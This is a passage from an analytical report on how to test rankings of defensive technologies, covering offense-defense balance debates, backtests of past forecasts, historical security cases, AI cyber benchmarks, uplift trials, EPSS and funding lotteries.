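| Nilsson | One balance for the whole international system | Length of wars, 1817–1992 | Contradicts the theory's assumption that wars are shorter when attack is easy |

These results don't show which codings are right, because each test checks both a coding and a theory. If wars were no more common in the periods labeled as good for attackers, the labels could be wrong, or easy conquest may not cause war. Fearon argues that easy conquest might instead make leaders more careful, because losing a war could mean losing the whole country. Van Evera accepts the logic but finds very few leaders who reasoned that way.

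Blagden's middle position seems the most plausible. Easy attack affects whether countries that already have a reason to fight go ahead, but it doesn't create the reason. If so, a technology could make attack much easier without causing any wars, because no country wanted one. He also warns against studying only the wars that happened, since in every one of them at least one side thought attacking was worth the risk. A funder therefore can't judge whether a past technology helped attackers by counting the wars that followed it.

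### Has the balance hardly changed?

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technology, thinks scholars have been trying to explain changes that mostly did not happen. He claims that the balance rarely shifts much, even during technological revolutions, and he offers evidence from three areas:

- In computing, costs have fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, yet neither hackers nor defenders have won a decisive advantage. American military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, roughly in line with the growth of the online economy.
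- In war, the share of people killed each year varied enormously between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-run trend. It was about the same in 1640, when soldiers used swords and horses, as in 1940, when they used tanks and aircraft.
- In biology, the cost of reading a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude, without a noticeable change in biological attacks.

Tabarrok suggests that the balance between attack and defense is stable because nearly every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and a hacker has to protect their own computers. If a technology makes either attack or defense easier, everyone who needs both gains something, so power may not shift much. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance needs strong evidence.

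This argument is a useful check on confident predictions, but his measures could miss a large shift. One critic replied that better defenses may change what people dare to build without changing the share they lose. During the Second World War, governments assembled teams of brilliant people to read each other's messages, and they sometimes succeeded. Today anybody can download encryption that is extremely hard to break directly. Without it, companies would have put much less of the economy online.

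Suppose, with invented numbers, that weak encryption leads companies to do $1 trillion of business online and lose 1% of it to thieves, while strong encryption leads them to do $20 trillion and lose the same 1%. The loss rate doesn't change and total losses rise from $10 billion to $200 billion, even though the defenders are far better off. To see the improvement, an evaluator would have to estimate how much business companies would do with weak encryption. Security spending might be a better measure than losses, as another critic suggested, but it also depends on how much people have to protect.

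War deaths are an even worse measure. The First World War strongly favored defenders in most accounts, yet it was one of the deadliest wars in history. Deaths depend heavily on how many soldiers a government can mobilize and how much its people will endure. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager 2024) describes a model, developed with Bressler and Dafoe, in which a strong advantage for attackers makes war more likely but also smaller and less destructive. An evaluator who looked only at average deaths could miss such a change, because one war every 50 years that kills a million people and one every five years that kills 100,000 both average 20,000 deaths a year.

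The lack of a trend is also less reassuring than it sounds. Deaths in Tabarrok's data swing between roughly 1 and 100 per 100,000 people a year, and a pandemic that caused a temporary spike in deaths would still be a catastrophe. Cheap sequencing is fairly recent, and reading DNA is only one of the skills an attacker needs. Critics also point out that the balance between states could stay the same while individuals become much more dangerous, as they did with explosives and rapid-fire guns. Tabarrok is probably right that dramatic technologies often have modest effects on wars between states, but his evidence doesn't cover a lone attacker with a new pathogen very well.

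### Which judgments are firm enough to use?

Labels for whole eras and rates of war or death are too unsettled to serve as test answers. Judgments about one technology, used in one way against one kind of target, are often much firmer. Few historians doubt that cannons made high medieval walls easier to breach, or that machine guns and barbed wire made it harder for infantry to cross open ground. Scholars can agree on these effects while disagreeing about whether conquest was easy or how many wars resulted. Encryption's effect is similarly clear against someone who intercepts a message and has no other way to read it.

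Railroads and tanks are poor test cases unless the question specifies who controls the tracks or how the army uses its tanks. Nuclear weapons are a good test case for the narrow question of whether a country becomes harder to conquer once it can retaliate, but a bad one for a general label, because Van Evera would consider "defense" the correct label and Adams would choose "deterrence".

Any answer also has to specify the date it applies to, because defenses change. A prediction in 1450 that cannons would help attackers would have been right about existing castles, but wrong about many of the fortresses that engineers later designed to resist cannon fire.

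## Would such a ranking have been right about past technologies?

Nobody appears to have published a full backtest of a defensive-benefit ranking. In a backtest, raters would rank past technologies using only the information available at an earlier date, and other people would compare that ranking with what happened. Researchers have checked many old technology forecasts, but mostly to see whether a technology arrived when predicted. A funder also needs to know whether the technology helped defenders, which is harder to predict and much harder to check.

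### How to run a backtest

An evaluator could do it in five steps:

1. Find a list of technologies that somebody compiled at the time, and draw cases from it at random.
2. Choose a freeze date and collect documents about each case from before that date.
3. Give the documents to raters who don't know the outcomes, and have them score and rank the cases with the method under test.
4. Have different people, who have not seen the scores, rank the same cases by how much each helped defenders over a fixed period, such as ten years.
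5. Calculate how closely the two orders agree.

Testing a ranking method on an old list of predicted technologies protects against survivorship bias, the tendency to study only what succeeded. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000, including satellite television, human hibernation and cheap ground-based missile defense. A method that put missile defense first in 1967 should lose credit, because no cheap and effective system arrived to prevent any harm. An evaluator who chose cases from memory would probably pick radar, vaccines and seat belts, and would miss that mistake.

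Scholars still dispute which eras favored attackers, so the people who code the outcomes need narrow questions. "Did encryption help defenders?" is too broad, but two coders could separately answer "Did encryption make intercepted messages harder for thieves to read between 1998 and 2007?" and then compare their answers.

*Evaluation designs for technology assessments and forecasts* (1977) distinguishes evaluations of one study from comparisons among several. A comparison would be more useful here. If one group rated 20 old technologies with the checklist and a second group voted on the same 20 without it, the evaluator could see whether the checklist improved on voting.

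### How much agreement is enough?

The usual measure of agreement between two orders is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of technologies and dᵢ is the difference between technology i's predicted and actual ranks. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. The formula assumes no ties. If some technologies tie, the evaluator gives them their average rank and calculates an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.

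Suppose a method ranks five technologies 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and their actual ranks turn out to be 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Of the 120 possible orders, 8 score 0.8 or higher, so a random ranking would do this well about 7% of the time.

With random rankings, ρ averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1). About 95% of the results fall within 1.96 standard deviations of zero, so a result is distinguishable from chance at the 5% level if it is further from zero than

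1.96 / √(n − 1)

For 10 technologies this is 1.96/3, or about 0.65. For 20 it is 1.96/√19, or about 0.45, and for 40 it is about 0.31.

A useful method could easily fail a small test. If a method's true correlation with the outcomes is 0.5, it would pass roughly three times in ten with 10 cases and six times in ten with 20. Mistakes in coding the outcomes make failure more likely. Suppose a method would correlate at 0.7 with the true order, but two independent groups of coders produce orders that correlate at only 0.6 with each other. The method's expected correlation with either group's order is then 0.7 × √0.6, or about 0.54, which would pass with 20 cases but not with 10.

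### Did the technologies arrive?

The nearest evidence comes from reviews of old technology forecasts. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had eight experts rate Kahn and Wiener's forecasts of 100 innovations on a five-point scale. Based on the average ratings, about 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate. The share was about 80% in computing and communications, and 50% or less in every other field, including defense.

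Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, notes that they said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. He considers other readings of that remark, but thinks the most likely one implies they were hugely overconfident.

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to energy. Mullins generally counted a forecast as right if the event happened within 30% of the predicted time span, so a 20-year forecast could be off by up to six years. Of the 128 technology forecasts, 47 were right (37%). Across all subjects, forecasts that extended numerical trends were right 48% of the time, and expert forecasts 16%. However, 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, so the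 low figure may reflect that report more than experts in general.

Military forecasters seem to have done better. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti collected 81 statements from the 1990s about the technology of 2020. Their sources included official studies, a magazine article and an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, and the average score was 0.76 out of 1. Statements about sensing, cyber operations and command systems scored 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection.

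The gap between 37% and 76% comes partly from different scoring rules. If somebody predicted in 1995 that a technology would be ready in 2020, and it was ready in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the prediction as a success, because they asked only whether the technology existed by 2020. Mullins would count it as a failure, because the technology came 15 years early and Mullins's rule allows 7.5. Kott and Perconti also gave partial credit, removed the forecasters' caveats and didn't count important technologies that the forecasters had missed.

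How far ahead a forecast looks may also affect its accuracy, though the evidence conflicts. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine possible influences on accuracy and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a significant effect. The success rate was 38–39% for forecasts of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. Mullins found almost no difference in accuracy between forecasts of ten years and forecasts of more than 20.

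### A defense analyst grades himself

Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution produced something closer to a ranking. In a book published in 2000, he predicted whether each of 29 military technologies would see moderate, high or revolutionary progress by 2020. O'Hanlon (2018), in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, went back and regraded them all:

| Forecast in 2000 | Regraded moderate | Regraded high | Regraded revolutionary |
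|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (19) | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| High (8) | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Revolutionary (2) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

He concludes that history has generally borne out his cautious forecast. He was right that most military technology would change slowly, at a time when many people expected a revolution. But his list did poorly as a ranking. He left 19 of the 29 grades unchanged, while a forecaster who had graded every technology "moderate" would have matched 24 of the final grades.

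The rank correlation between his two sets of grades is about 0.38, just above the 0.37 needed for statistical significance with 29 cases. Nearly all of it comes from computer hardware and computer software, the two technologies he had expected to be revolutionary. Without them the correlation falls to 0.05, so his expectations for the other 27 were almost unrelated to his later grades. Anyone who had followed the steady fall in computing costs could have put hardware and software at the top.

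His explanation of the misses is more useful to a funder than the grades. O'Hanlon expected much better computers but underestimated how vulnerable they would make the armed forces that relied on them. He thinks this may be the most consequential development of the period. He had predicted the technology correctly but missed much of who would benefit from it. He also underestimated robotics, because he examined technologies one at a time and robots improved through a combination of several. A rater who fills in a checklist for one technology at a time could make the same mistake.

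Older evidence supports this. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about technological change itself. Expertise in the field made no difference. IARPA later ran a tournament in which about 15,000 people forecast some 1,000 scientific and technical milestones. Matheny told Harbert, in *IARPA's New Director Wants You to Surprise Him*, that the crowd significantly outperformed both statistical forecasts and small groups of experts. But the milestones were things like the fastest supercomputer at the end of 2013, and a crowd that can predict that may be no better than anyone else at predicting who will benefit from it.

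Even for arrival, these records are hard to interpret. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found it difficult to learn much of value from past forecasting exercises, because many forecasts were vague, few forecasters gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple rival forecast to compare with. The "moderate for everything" forecast is such a rival, and comparing O'Hanlon's list with it changes the verdict on the list considerably.

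### SATAN, April 1995

Three computing cases show how a backtest of defensive benefit might go. The earliest is a program that searches networks for known weaknesses. In their 1993 paper *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into it*, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema explained why they wrote it. They observed that intruders were breaking into computers all over the world every day, often by methods that were hard to detect, and they hoped to "increase security by raising awareness". They called the program the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, or SATAN, and planned to release it on April 5, 1995.

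A rater with a freeze date of April 4 would have plenty to read. Fisher wrote in *A Look at SATAN*, for an American government response team, that the program would be free to anyone on the internet. Anderson warned other users in *SATAN is coming April 5th. Have you read about it?* (1995) that it was "great for administrators and hackers alike". He thought it even worse that most of the program would run without administrator privileges. There was so much speculation that AUSCERT, the Australian response team, published *An overview of SATAN* (1995) two days before the release to clear up the confusion.

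The evaluator would have to check the dates of these documents. The CERT Coordination Center, the main American response team, first wrote its advisory about a test version, updated it when the official release came out, and revised it again in 1997. Raters who got the current text could learn things that nobody knew on April 4.

The checklist gives no clear answer for SATAN. Everybody would get it on the same day, so accessibility scores about zero. It favors defenders in that many administrators had no way to find weaknesses, while skilled intruders already did, but it also favors attackers by giving amateurs a skill they lacked. As with the AI flaw finder, two careful raters could easily disagree about whether the total is positive or negative.

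The disaster some people feared did not show up in the records. Security incidents reported to CERT rose only from 2,340 in 1994 to 2,412 in 1995, although the internet was growing very fast. But administrators did not rush to repair their systems either. In late 1996 Farmer surveyed about 1,700 prominent sites, including banks and government agencies, and found serious weaknesses in roughly two-thirds of them. The computer scientist Ed Felten said in *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack* that the numbers didn't surprise him.

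Nobody knows how many break-ins there would have been without SATAN, and similar scanners were already available, so a coder would probably record a small effect in an uncertain direction. That result would count against a rater who predicted catastrophe, but it wouldn't show whether +1 or −1 was the better rating.

### Public encryption, 1997

Strong encryption had been spreading for several years by the end of 1997, despite American export controls. A National Research Council committee concluded in 1996 that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, told Congress in 1997 that unbreakable encryption would let drug lords, terrorists and violent gangs communicate with impunity. Two cryptographers, Adam Young and Moti Yung, described in 1996 how a virus could encrypt a victim's files and hold them for ransom.

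A rater with these documents could have foreseen the main benefit and both of the main harms. Their size was harder to predict, and it depends on when the coders measure it. By the end of 2007, American courts had recorded no wiretaps in which encryption kept investigators from reading the messages. The first such cases appeared in the figures for 2012, and by the late 2010s there were hundreds a year. Ransomware was also a minor problem in 2007, but in 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted hospitals across Britain. Coders who judged encryption over ten years would therefore rank it higher than coders who judged it over twenty.

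Encryption probably belongs near the top in either case, because so much banking and shopping now depends on it. Criminals could already download strong encryption before the government relaxed its export rules in 2000, so the change helped them little. Coders asked about "encryption" would use a different baseline from coders asked about "relaxing the export rules", so the evaluator has to tell them which one to use.

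### Memory-safe languages, 2015

Rust, a memory-safe language that doesn't slow programs down much, reached its first stable version in May 2015. The evidence that memory safety would help defenders was already strong. *SoK: Eternal War in Memory*, a 2013 survey, described memory errors as a problem more than 30 years old and reported that real attacks could defeat every protection then in use. In 2014, a memory error called Heartbleed exposed passwords and keys on a large share of the web's secure servers.

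Raters would have had little trouble judging asymmetry, but they would have been much less sure whether anybody would use the language. Memory-safe languages had existed for decades, and programmers still wrote operating systems in C and C++, mostly for speed. A rater who put Java first in 1995 for the same reasons would have waited a long time to see much effect on operating systems.

The best-known outcome is from Google's Android phone system, where memory errors made up 76% of security flaws in 2019, 35% in 2022 and 24% in 2024. The number of memory flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not fall only because people found more flaws of other kinds.

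The total number of flaws stayed at around 20 a month over those years, but replacing memory flaws with other flaws was still a real gain, because memory flaws were much more dangerous. In 2022 they accounted for 86% of the critical flaws. A coder who looked only at the total would miss this benefit. Google also improved its testing and other protections during the same period, so the fall in memory flaws can't all be attributed to Rust.

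Android's programmers achieved this mainly by writing new code in safe languages, while finding and fixing flaws in the old code over time. The case therefore supports memory-safe languages strongly, and AI translation of old code, one of the four running examples, less strongly.

A method that ranked memory-safe languages and encryption above SATAN would have done well on these cases. But three technologies can be ordered in only six ways, so a random ranking would be exactly right one time in six. All three cases are also famous, and the purpose of using an old list is to avoid relying on famous cases.

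### When policy changes the outcome

Vanston, the chairman of a forecasting company, notes that the best forecasts often fail to come true because decision makers worked to prevent the predicted outcome. If raters in 1990 had called a chemical highly dangerous and governments had then banned it, coders in 2000 would find that it had done little harm, so the rating would look wrong even if it had been correct.

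Policy can also change the technology itself. American export rules led companies in the 1990s to sell versions of their products with deliberately weakened encryption. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using those old, weak keys, which cost about $100 in rented computing to break. Coders could attribute this damage to encryption or to the export rules. To separate these, raters could score each technology twice, once for free release and once for restricted release, and the evaluator could check the score for whichever policy governments chose.

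### Raters who already know the answer

Hindsight is hard to remove even when raters try. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events and told some of them how the events ended. Those people judged the reported ending more likely than people who weren't told, even when he asked them to answer as if they hadn't known it.

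Hiding the names of the technologies helps a little, but most security experts would recognize a free network scanner from 1995 even without its name. The evaluator could ask raters to name each technology after scoring it, then separately analyze the cases they failed to identify. Obscure items from old lists would work best because raters are less likely to recognize them, although their outcomes are usually harder to classify.

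Language models make the problem worse, because their training data covers almost every technology in this section and what became of it. A model that ranks memory-safe languages first "as of 2015" may be repeating Android's results from that data. Removing names is a doubtful remedy for models too. Lorenz and Fritz's panels lost nearly all their accuracy on one benchmark without names, so removing them might also remove legitimate information along with the answers.

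Using a model whose training ended before the outcomes occurred avoids most of this. For example, a model trained on text up to 2023 could rank technologies from a list published that year, and coders could already check three years of results. That is long enough to partly judge a tool for finding software flaws, but too short for most vaccines. The model would also be far weaker than current ones, so a poor result would be only weak evidence about how well a current model ranks technologies.

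## What evidence would show that a ranking works?

Even in a careful backtest, the raters may already know the answers. An evaluator can avoid this problem by testing a ranking on technologies whose effects nobody knows yet. The quickest such test compares two panels' lists and takes a few weeks. The most demanding one checks a published ranking against later events, which may take ten years.

### Do two panels produce the same order?

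Reliability is the cheapest thing to test. Two panels rank the same list from the same documents, without talking to each other, and the evaluator measures how far they agree. Kendall's tau does this by looking at every pair of technologies:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Here n is the number of technologies, C is the number of pairs that both panels put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Like Spearman's correlation, tau runs from −1 for reversed lists to 1 for identical ones.

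| Technology | Panel 1's rank | Panel 2's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into memory-safe code | 1 | 2 |
| Indoor air filters | 2 | 1 |
| Microbial forensics | 3 | 4 |
| AI flaw finder | 4 | 3 |
| AI protein design | 5 | 5 |

In this invented example, the panels disagree on two of the ten pairs of technologies (code translation against air filters, and forensics against the flaw finder), so τ = (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. A panel that ranked at random would agree with Panel 1 at least this well about 12% of the time (14 of the 120 possible orders), so a list of five is too short to prove much. With 40 technologies, a τ above about 0.22 would be statistically significant at the 5% level, but at 0.22 the panels would still disagree on about 39% of the pairs. A funder with money for five projects should also count how many projects appear in both panels' top five.

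Low agreement between panels limits how accurate their rankings can be. When two panels put a pair in opposite orders, one of them is wrong. At a tau of 0.6, they disagree about a fifth of the pairs, so their average accuracy is at most 90%. At a tau of 0.2, the limit is 80%. High agreement doesn't show that the rankings are accurate, because both panels may be wrong about the pairs they agree on. This is a particular risk with panels of language models, which may all be copies of one model.

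### Attack and defense on the same systems

An evaluator with a working prototype can measure what it does for each side. *BountyBench* (2025) does this for AI agents, using 25 real software systems and 40 flaws for which companies had offered rewards of between $10 and $30,485. An agent gets up to three attempts to detect a new flaw, exploit a given one or patch a given one. The latest published scores cover ten agents from the first half of 2025, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench*, a database of individual runs, also lists ten. These are five of them:

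| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5% | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Custom agent with o3 | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |

OpenAI's o3 is much better at patching than exploiting inside the company's coding product, but about equally good at both inside a custom agent. *BountyBench* suggests that this is because coding products have file-editing tools, which help more with patches than with attacks. OpenAI's product with o3 also refused 14.1% of the time, and an attacker could switch to a model that doesn't refuse. The apparent advantage for defenders therefore comes at least partly from the product built around the model.

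The patch scores are also high because the agent is told about the flaw. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), which studies programs that manage money on a blockchain, cites a patching score of 90.2% for a model that got a hint about what was broken. The best agent it tested scored only 47.5% at finding flaws. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) sets a task closer to a real defender's. The agent gets a body of code and a description of the threats, but isn't told what is wrong, where, or in how many places. The best agent succeeded 67% of the time on the first try and 79% of the time within four tries.

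The task is deliberately this hard because an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to repair all of them. If a program has five flaws and an agent has a 90% chance of repairing each one, it will repair all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). An evaluator who subtracted the exploit score from the patch score would miss this.

Newer models pass nearly every task in some older tests. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol passes 97.3% of one set of 300 repair tasks, but doubts that this measures skill. The flaws were public, so the model may have memorized the official patches, and a patch can pass by blocking only the one attack that the test tries. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) uses more recent flaws and also compares each patched program with the maintainers' version on hidden inputs. Its top overall score in November 2026 was 80.4%, but that figure combines triggering flaws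 with patching them, so a funder needs the separate scores. Vals AI also counts refusals as failures, which is probably the main reason GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, scored 41% while the far cheaper GPT-6 Luna scored 76%.

Agents can also compete directly, as in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), where defending agents patched flaws 54.3% of the time and attacking agents got in 28.3% of the time. The defenders' advantage disappeared when they had to meet operational constraints, such as keeping the service running.

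To score a candidate tool, an evaluator would run attack and defense tasks with and without it and compare the gains. The comparison can show which side the tool helps more on these tasks, but not whether a hospital will install the patches.

### Trials with novices, and with defenders

A randomized uplift trial measures what people achieve with a tool, which is closer to what a ranking has to predict. The largest public trial in laboratory biology is the Active Site study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which compared novices with and without language models. Most forecasters failed to predict its result. The novices worked alone on five tasks: using a pipette, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. They got safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and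 had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged success didn't know who had used language models.

Very few people in either group completed all three core tasks. By a standard calculation, a trial with such low success rates needs about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate. This trial had about a quarter as many.

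Partial progress was more informative. People with language models did better on four of the five tasks. For example, 69% of them grew cells successfully, against 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that people with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is less trustworthy than the planned comparison. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

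Even a range this wide can help with a ranking. Suppose the same models help defenders cut the loss from a successful attack by 20%, and attackers' chance of success rises by the factor measured in the trial, which is a large assumption. The models then reduce total harm only if that factor is below 1.25, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The estimate of 1.4 is above that threshold, but the range includes values below it. The 20% is also made up, because nobody has run the equivalent trial with defenders.

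That gap is the best argument for Moulange's proposal to run such trials with expert defenders in government, universities and industry. More trials with novices would narrow the estimate for only one type of attacker. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, recruited 57 novices for tasks done entirely on a computer. Such tests are easier to run, but Hong and colleagues found a difference between models' scores on biology benchmarks and how much they help in the lab.

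Experts are scarce, so a trial with defenders should test each of them more than once. Thirty outbreak analysts could each work through 20 simulated outbreaks, using the new tool for ten chosen at random and their current tools for the other ten. That would give 600 results. The evaluator could record how long each analyst takes to identify the pathogen and how often they get it wrong.

A good result would show that the tool helps defenders who use it, but not that most defenders will use it or that attackers won't find a way around it.

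### Who gets the tool first?

A funder can learn about both while a tool spreads. Few programs can reach everyone at once. OpenAI's subsidized tools and training for people who protect essential services, for instance, will reach some water companies before others. If a lottery decides the order, the places still waiting become a fair comparison group. Medical researchers call this design a stepped-wedge trial.

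Suppose 40 hospitals join a program that tests and installs patches, with ten hospitals joining every three months. Before the program starts, a typical hospital takes 60 days to install a serious patch. After three months, the first ten hospitals take 30 days, and those still waiting to join take 50, perhaps because a widely reported attack led all the hospitals to patch faster. The program's effect is therefore the 20-day difference between the two groups, rather than the full 30-day drop in the first group.

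The evaluator would do better to measure patching delays than attacks. If 2% of hospitals suffer a serious attack each year, a group of 40 will have about one a year, which is far too few to compare. A program covering thousands of hospitals could count attacks directly.

Attackers who change targets can distort the comparison. Suppose that without a program, criminals would attack 20 hospitals in the first group and 20 in the waiting group. The program protects the first group, so the criminals move 10 of those attacks to the waiting group. The evaluator counts 10 attacks against 30 and concludes that the program cut attacks by two-thirds, but the total is still 40. Defenses against disease have the opposite problem. Clean air in one school also protects families at the next, which makes the benefit look too small. Comparing whole regions reduces both errors but leaves fewer places to compare.

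### A ranking that faces results every month

Each of these tests covers only one technology at a time. To test a whole ranking, a funder can register it by publishing the order, the questions whose answers will show whether it was right, and the date for answering them. Outsiders score it years later. If parts of the list would help attackers, the funder can publish a hash of the list now and the list itself later, as Anthropic does with software flaws.

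No funder seems to have done this for defensive technologies, but computer security has a good precedent. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit each publicly known software flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an association of security teams, publishes new scores every day. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version of EPSS, a machine-learning model with 1,477 inputs, including whether anyone has published code that exploits the flaw.

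They judge a rule for choosing repairs by two measures:

- *Efficiency*, which statisticians call precision, is the share of the repaired flaws that attackers went on to exploit.
- *Coverage*, or recall, is the share of the exploited flaws that the rule would have repaired.

A company can get perfect coverage by repairing everything, so the two measures belong together. Jacobs and colleagues scored several rules against the attacks recorded in December 2022:

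| Rule for choosing repairs | Share of all flaws repaired | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS severity of 9.1 or higher | about 15% | 6.1% | 33.5% |
| Highest EPSS scores, same effort | about 15% | 24.1% | 90.4% |
| EPSS of 0.36 or higher | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |
| US government's list of exploited flaws | 0.5% | 53.2% | 5.9% |
| Flaws in Metasploit, a public set of attack tools | about 1% | 60.5% | 14.9% |

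For the same amount of work, EPSS covered almost three times as many exploited flaws as CVSS, a severity score whose formula closely matches its makers' opinions. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since CVSS measures how bad a flaw is and was never meant to predict attacks, but it matters to the many companies that use CVSS to decide what to repair first.

EPSS has kept improving. Empirical Security, which maintains the model, reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that version 5, released in June 2026, scored 0.633 on a measure where a random guess gets about 0.025 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data. The company sells support for EPSS, and *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that the underlying data and code are not public. But anyone can download the scores for any past day and check them against their own records of attacks.

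The record also has gaps because it comes mostly from sensors on public-facing networks, which rarely detect attacks on medical devices or factory equipment. It counts attempts whether or not they succeed, so EPSS predicts only part of the harm formula and leaves out the loss.

A ranking of technologies will never have as much data as EPSS. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports evidence of attacks on about 12,000 flaws every month, and each prediction can be checked after 30 days. The 78.5% efficiency in the table is based on about 6,700 flaws, so its margin of error is roughly one percentage point. If a funder backs ten technologies and eight turn out to help defenders, the margin of error on that 80% success rate is about 25 points, and the funder may have waited ten years for the result.

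Funders could get more results by pooling their lists and asking several early questions about each technology, such as whether 100 hospitals will be using it within three years. Ten funders with 40 projects each and five questions per project would have 2,000 answers. Answers about the same project tend to be correlated, so they would provide less evidence than 2,000 independent ones. They would also mostly measure adoption, which is easier to predict than harm.

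### When the ranking moves the money

The hardest problem is that a ranking changes the results used to judge it. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) notes that companies may repair flaws with high EPSS scores sooner. If attackers then give up on those flaws, a correct warning counts as a false alarm. Jacobs and colleagues add that attackers could turn to low-scoring flaws because defenders leave them for later, though in 2023 the researchers knew of no evidence of this. The sensors give EPSS some protection because they record an attempted attack even when the target has already repaired the flaw.

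A funder's ranking is hard to check against outcomes because it helps determine them. Suppose two projects are equally good, and a funder with money for five ranks one of them fifth and the other sixth. The fifth gets built and prevents $8 million of harm a year. The sixth runs out of money and prevents nothing. Ten years later, the ranking appears to have been right about both, although a coin toss would have been just as good a way to choose between them.

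One partial remedy is to choose by lottery among projects whose scores are too close to separate. A funder might pay for the three projects that are clearly best, reject the ones that are clearly worse, and draw two winners from the eight in between. The Health Research Council of New Zealand and the British Academy already award some grants by lottery among applications that pass a quality check. Because the winners are drawn at random, any consistent difference between winners and losers comes from the money. If the losers find other backers and do just as well, the funder learns that such projects would have gone ahead without its money, which is otherwise one of the hardest inputs to estimate.

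A lottery among near-ties sacrifices little, since the funder had no good reason to prefer one of them. But it can't show whether the top of the list is better than the middle, because every project at the top gets funded. To test that, the funder would have to give every acceptable project some chance of funding, perhaps 80% near the top and 20% in the middle. The analysis would then weight each funded project in inverse proportion to its chance, so one that had a 20% chance would count five times. This wider lottery sacrifices more, because some money goes to projects the funder thinks are worse. Projects that could seriously help attackers should be left out of the draw.

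At two winners a year, a single funder would have only 20 after ten years, so lotteries need pooling across funders as much as registered rankings do.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

A ranking can be quite inaccurate and still be worth using. Suppose 40 projects ask for $1 million each and the funder has $5 million. The average project would prevent $2 million of harm, with a standard deviation of $3 million, so some would do damage. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top five of 40 are on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean score. With a correlation of ρ between scores and true benefits, the five chosen projects can be expected to prevent, in millions of dollars,

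5 × (2 + 1.6 × 3 × ρ) = 10 + 24ρ

An even split gives each project an eighth of its requested funding. If benefits are proportional to money, the split prevents $10 million of harm in total, so any ranking with a positive correlation does better. If the ranking costs $500,000, the funder can pay for only four and a half projects, but the break-even correlation is only about 0.05.

A simple rule is much harder to beat. Suppose the funder could instead pick the projects that attackers would gain least from stealing, and this free rule has a correlation of 0.25 with true benefits. The rule would prevent $16 million of harm, and the $500,000 ranking would need a correlation of about 0.32 to beat it.

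An even split can also be harder to beat if small grants achieve much of what full grants would. If a project's benefit grows with the square root of its money, an eighth of the money buys about 35% of the benefit, and the even split prevents $28 million. Even a free ranking would then need a correlation of about 0.76 to do better, which probably no current method can reach. This supports splitting money among small software projects, where a few months of one programmer's time may provide much of the benefit, but not among vaccine factories, which are useless when only an eighth built.

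Showing that a ranking beats a decent simple rule, with 0.32 against 0.25 for example, would take hundreds or thousands of scored projects. With a single list of 40, 0.32 can barely be distinguished from zero. A funder can learn more from the available cases by concentrating on the projects where the ranking and the rule disagree, since only those can show which method chooses better. If each method chooses five projects and they agree on three, the funder can fund those three and draw lots among the four that only one method chose.
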